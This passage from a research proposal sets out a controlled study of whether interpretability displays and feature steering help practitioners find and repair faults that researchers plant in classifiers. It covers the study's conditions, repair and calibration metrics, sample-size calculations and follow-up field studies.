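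Hullman also argues that no explanation can raise the benchmark, because it only repackages information that the model's inputs and outputs already contain. This needs some qualification for debugging, where the unknown is the model itself. Two classifiers can give the same answer for the same photograph, one because of the animal and the other because of a tag. A display of their internals could reveal this difference when that single answer can't. Hullman is right in principle, since someone with unlimited time could also find the difference by running both classifiers on many photographs with and without tags. But an engineer with only an hour may benefit a lot from the display.

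People may not use the extra information even when they have it. Guo and colleagues tested this by having a language model, standing in for people, judge a model that may or may not have learned from toxic comments. The top three SAE features contained nearly all the useful information, yet showing the judge five features improved its accuracy by only four percentage points. Since the judge was not human, this is only weak evidence of what human auditors would do.

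### Models with hidden faults

The controlled study described from here on is a proposal based on gaps in existing work. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) would class it as "application-grounded" because it involves real people doing real tasks. The paper contrasts this with evaluations that use simplified tasks, often done by people without expertise, and with computed scores that involve no people.

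The participants would be people who maintain models as part of their work. Each would receive a trained model of a kind they know, its data, and an hour to decide whether something is wrong and, if so, repair it.

The researchers would plant faults that nobody can guess from a single input. SemanticLens participants could see the lettering on the banana, and Labarta and colleagues suggest testing subtler faults, such as a reliance on texture. For example, the researchers could compress all training images of one class slightly more than the rest, or give all business articles in a news dataset the same unusual punctuation. They would then add the signal to other inputs to confirm that each model uses it, as Adebayo's team did with hospital tags. They would also train a fault-free version of each model on the same data without the signal.

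Some of the models would have no planted fault, and participants would know roughly how many. If every model had a planted fault, a participant who reported a fault in every one would get a perfect score. But a model without a planted fault may still have a natural one. If a participant reports that a supposedly sound classifier relies on image borders, the researchers should change the borders and check whether the predictions change before counting the report as a false alarm.

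### Five conditions

| Condition | What participants can use |
|---|---|
| Usual workflow | Their own code, error tables, changed inputs, prompts and retraining |
| Viewing internals | The usual workflow, plus a display of features with labels and example images |
| Viewing and intervention | All of that, plus controls to change features and rerun the model |
| Shuffled labels | The same display and controls, but each feature has another feature's label and images |
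| Automatic selection | No participants, because software chooses the repair |

All participants should be able to submit the same kinds of repair. Otherwise, people with sliders might do better only because they can make an extra kind of repair. Someone in the viewing condition could still ask the researchers to suppress a feature permanently, but would have to decide without first seeing its effect.

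Comparing the usual workflow with viewing shows how much the display helps, and comparing viewing with intervention shows how much it helps to try a change before submitting it. For either comparison to be fair, participants who have used their own workflow for years need proper practice with the display on models outside the study.

Shuffling the labels tests whether participants use the features' meanings. The attributions and the sliders' effects would still be real, so participants could work down the list and watch the output. If they repaired as many models with wrong labels as with correct ones, the labels would not be helping. That would not be very surprising, because Wang and colleagues found only a weak link between how interpretable an SAE's features are and how well they steer.

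Another study that Guo and colleagues reanalysed, in which people had to spot deceptive hotel reviews, used this kind of control. Highlighting the words that mattered to the model raised accuracy by 10 percentage points, but highlighting random words raised it by 7, and the confidence intervals overlap. Without the random condition, the researchers could easily have credited the whole improvement to the content of the explanation. In the proposed study, participants should know beforehand that some labels may be wrong, as some may be in real displays.

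A study can show what human judgement adds by comparing participants with software that selects features automatically from the same data. The software could be a script that tries the top-ranked features in turn, or a method like CorrSteer.

Doshi-Velez and Kim also recommend a comparison with explanations written by people. Here, that could be a half-page note from the model's previous maintainer, and a study could test whether the note helps more than the display.

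### What to measure

The main outcome is repair on held-out data, meaning examples that the participant has not seen. The examples should be ones where the planted signal points to the wrong answer. A simple measure is the share of the lost accuracy that the repair restores:

repair = (accuracy after − accuracy before) / (accuracy of the sound twin − accuracy before)

If accuracy rises from 60% to 84% and the twin reaches 90%, the model has gained 24 of a possible 30 percentage points, so the repair is 0.8. For a yes-or-no result, the researchers could count a model as repaired if the repair is at least 0.5 and accuracy on unaffected examples falls by no more than one percentage point. They should choose these limits before the study starts.

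Damage elsewhere is the share of correct answers that become wrong after a repair, measured separately for each group of examples. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) examines whether easily computed statistics, such as which features tend to be active together, can forecast a feature's side effects before anyone steers it. If a tool displayed such forecasts, measuring this damage would show whether they help people choose less harmful repairs.

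For diagnosis, participants should name the cause in writing and predict what the model will do with ten new inputs, some with the planted signal and some without. Raters who don't know which condition each participant was in should judge the written answers. Shuffled labels would probably harm diagnosis more than repair.

The false-alarm rate is the share of sound models in which a participant reports a fault that further tests don't confirm. The measured time should include waiting for the model to run or retrain. The researchers should count a failed attempt as taking the full hour, since otherwise people who give up early would look efficient.

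For confidence, participants would state the probability q that their repair will pass the held-out test. The researchers can score this as (q − y)², where y is 1 if the repair passes and 0 if it fails, and lower scores are better. Someone who says 90% scores 0.01 if the repair passes and 0.81 if it fails. Participants gain nothing by exaggerating. If their true belief is p, their expected score is

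p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

and its slope with respect to q is 2(q − p), so the score is lowest at q = p. Hullman, Kale and Hartline recommend rules with this property, known as proper scoring rules. A group that says 90% on average and succeeds 60% of the time is clearly overconfident.

Participants should also estimate the probability that the model has a fault before they decide what to do. Their estimates separate two problems that need different remedies. A participant who says 10% after seeing a display that reveals a fault has misread the display or doesn't believe it, while one who says 90% and then leaves the model alone has understood the display but chosen badly.

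### Testing feedback, data curation and steering

The five conditions fit steering most directly. Participants would submit a fixed setting, such as "suppress these two features completely", and the researchers would apply it to every held-out input, so participants could not adjust the slider for each example. The study should also include a change of equal size to randomly chosen features. For language models, it should include a prompt written for the same purpose, because DimSteer's users felt about equally successful with prompts and sliders.

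In feedback studies, participants see the result only after the model is retrained, so they can't learn from each correction. The control is a model retrained for just as long without their marks. As a counterpart to the shuffled labels, some participants would judge heatmaps that belong to other images. The researchers should test the retrained model on images that nobody marked, and should not use heatmaps to measure success. At least two people should mark each set of images independently, to show how much the repair depends on who marks the images.

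For data curation, the researchers would retrain the model from the same starting point on each participant's edited dataset. They would compare the results with those from datasets in which the same number of examples to change were picked by software or at random. They would repeat the training several times for each dataset, because results can vary between runs on the same data. They should also train a different type of model on the edited data to see whether the correction carries over.

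### How many participants

All eight SemanticLens participants corrected both faults, but that doesn't tell us much about the true success rate. The usual 95% confidence interval for 8 successes out of 8 has a lower limit x that satisfies

x⁸ = 0.025

which gives x ≈ 0.63. In other words, if only 63% of practitioners could correct the faults, eight successes in a row would still happen 2.5% of the time.

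Comparing two conditions takes far more people. Suppose 60% of people repair their model in one condition and 80% in the other, and each person works on one model in one condition. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each condition needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.2) / (0.8 − 0.6)² ≈ 78

people, or roughly 80. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The other terms are the variances of the two results and the square of the difference.

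A difference of 20 percentage points may be optimistic. Guo and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 370 studies, which found that explanations did not significantly improve people's decisions with AI. Distinguishing 60% from 70% would take about 350 people per condition. Testing four comparisons instead of one also increases the chance of a false positive, and a simple correction for this raises the original 80 people per condition to about 110.

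A repeated-measures design, in which each person repairs one model in each of two conditions, needs 80 people instead of 160 because the same people serve in both. If people who do well in one condition also tend to do well in the other (a correlation of 0.3), about 55 are enough, because comparing each person's results across conditions removes some of the variation between people. With two models per condition, the number falls to about 28. These figures are rough and assume that everyone benefits about equally from the tool.

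People who work in more than one condition learn as they go. Counterbalancing the order, so that half of the participants start with each condition, keeps practice from favouring either one. Researchers should also swap which models go with which condition, in case some faults are easier than others. The SemanticLens study neither counterbalanced the order nor swapped the models.

Counterbalancing can't remove every order effect. Someone who learns from the display that a classifier can rely on image compression may check for compression in the next model even without the display, which would make the usual workflow look better than it is. The researchers can check for this by comparing only each person's first model, though this leaves fewer people per condition. A separate group is safer for the shuffled labels, because anyone who notices wrong labels may distrust correct ones later.

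The number of faults matters as well as the number of people. If 28 people all work on the same four models, the results can be quite precise for those models but provide little evidence about a fifth. It would be better to prepare twenty or more models with different faults and give each participant a few at random.

### Following repairs at work

A controlled study can show that practitioners are able to use a tool, but not that they will use it in their normal work or that it will change what they do there. A field study could test both by following several teams for six months or a year. Each time someone reports a fault in a model, the software would randomly allow or block the team's use of the display for that fault. Either way, the engineer would write down a planned response before starting and the actual response afterwards.

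Recording the planned response is useful only if both groups do it, because plans also change without a display. Suppose the decision changes for 14 of 40 faults with the display and for 9 of 40 without it. The display then accounts for about 5 changed decisions, not 14, and that estimate is uncertain with so few faults. Someone outside the team should also judge whether the new decisions were better.

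The records should include actions that users take outside the tool in response to what it shows, as the list by Mansi and colleagues does. An engineer who sees a feature for hospital tags might call the hospital to ask about them. Others might delay a release or ask a colleague who knows the data.

The study should also record whether each repair survives the next model update. The team would keep the examples that revealed the fault and run them again on the new version. Curated data should continue to help if the team trains the new model on it. A steering setting is more fragile because it refers to a numbered feature in an SAE trained on the old model, and the new model's SAE may have no matching feature. A fault can also disappear because the new model is better. If the team has the resources, it could train a second copy of the new version without the repair to see whether the fault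 returns.

Field studies complement studies with planted faults but can't replace them, because nobody knows for certain which faults exist in the field. Engineers may also apply what they learned from the display to faults they have to handle without it, and a company may not want to publish a list of its models' failures.

### Scarce participants and small studies

The simplest version of the controlled study would require 320 practitioners, 80 in each of the four conditions that need participants. At an hour of training and an hour of work each, that is 640 hours of skilled time, not counting the researchers' own. Comparing just two conditions with separate groups would require 160 people and 320 hours. The version with 28 people and four models each would take about 140 hours, which is still a lot to ask of working practitioners.

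Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest making experts easier to recruit by giving them a shorter or partial task. For example, some participants could diagnose faults while others make repairs from a written diagnosis. Sharing materials would also help. In their seminar report, *Explainability in Focus*, Stumpf, Teso and Daly call for experimental designs that other researchers can reuse. If one team published its faulty models, the matching models without faults, the instructions and the scoring code, ten laboratories could each test eight people and combine the results.

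Simulated participants can help prepare a study. Hullman, Kale and Hartline recommend simulating ideal decisions beforehand to check that the task can reveal a difference. A language model could also work through the tasks to catch unclear instructions or faults that are too easy to find. But we could not use its success rate to estimate how often an engineer succeeds.

Small qualitative studies are still worth doing, because they are good at revealing problems that the researchers did not anticipate. If a misunderstanding affects 30% of users, the chance that it appears at least once among eight people is

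1 − 0.7⁸ ≈ 0.94

Eight interviews are enough to discover most common problems, but not to measure how common they are. If a problem affects 5% of users, the chance that at least one of the eight participants will encounter it is only about 34%. In the SemanticLens interviews, most participants misunderstood the slider, and recruiting 320 people before fixing that would be wasteful.

A small study can also use some parts of the larger design with little extra effort. Researchers can test every correction that participants submit on several thousand new examples without taking more of the participants' time. They can also include one sound model to see whether people report faults that aren't there, though this adds perhaps half an hour per person.
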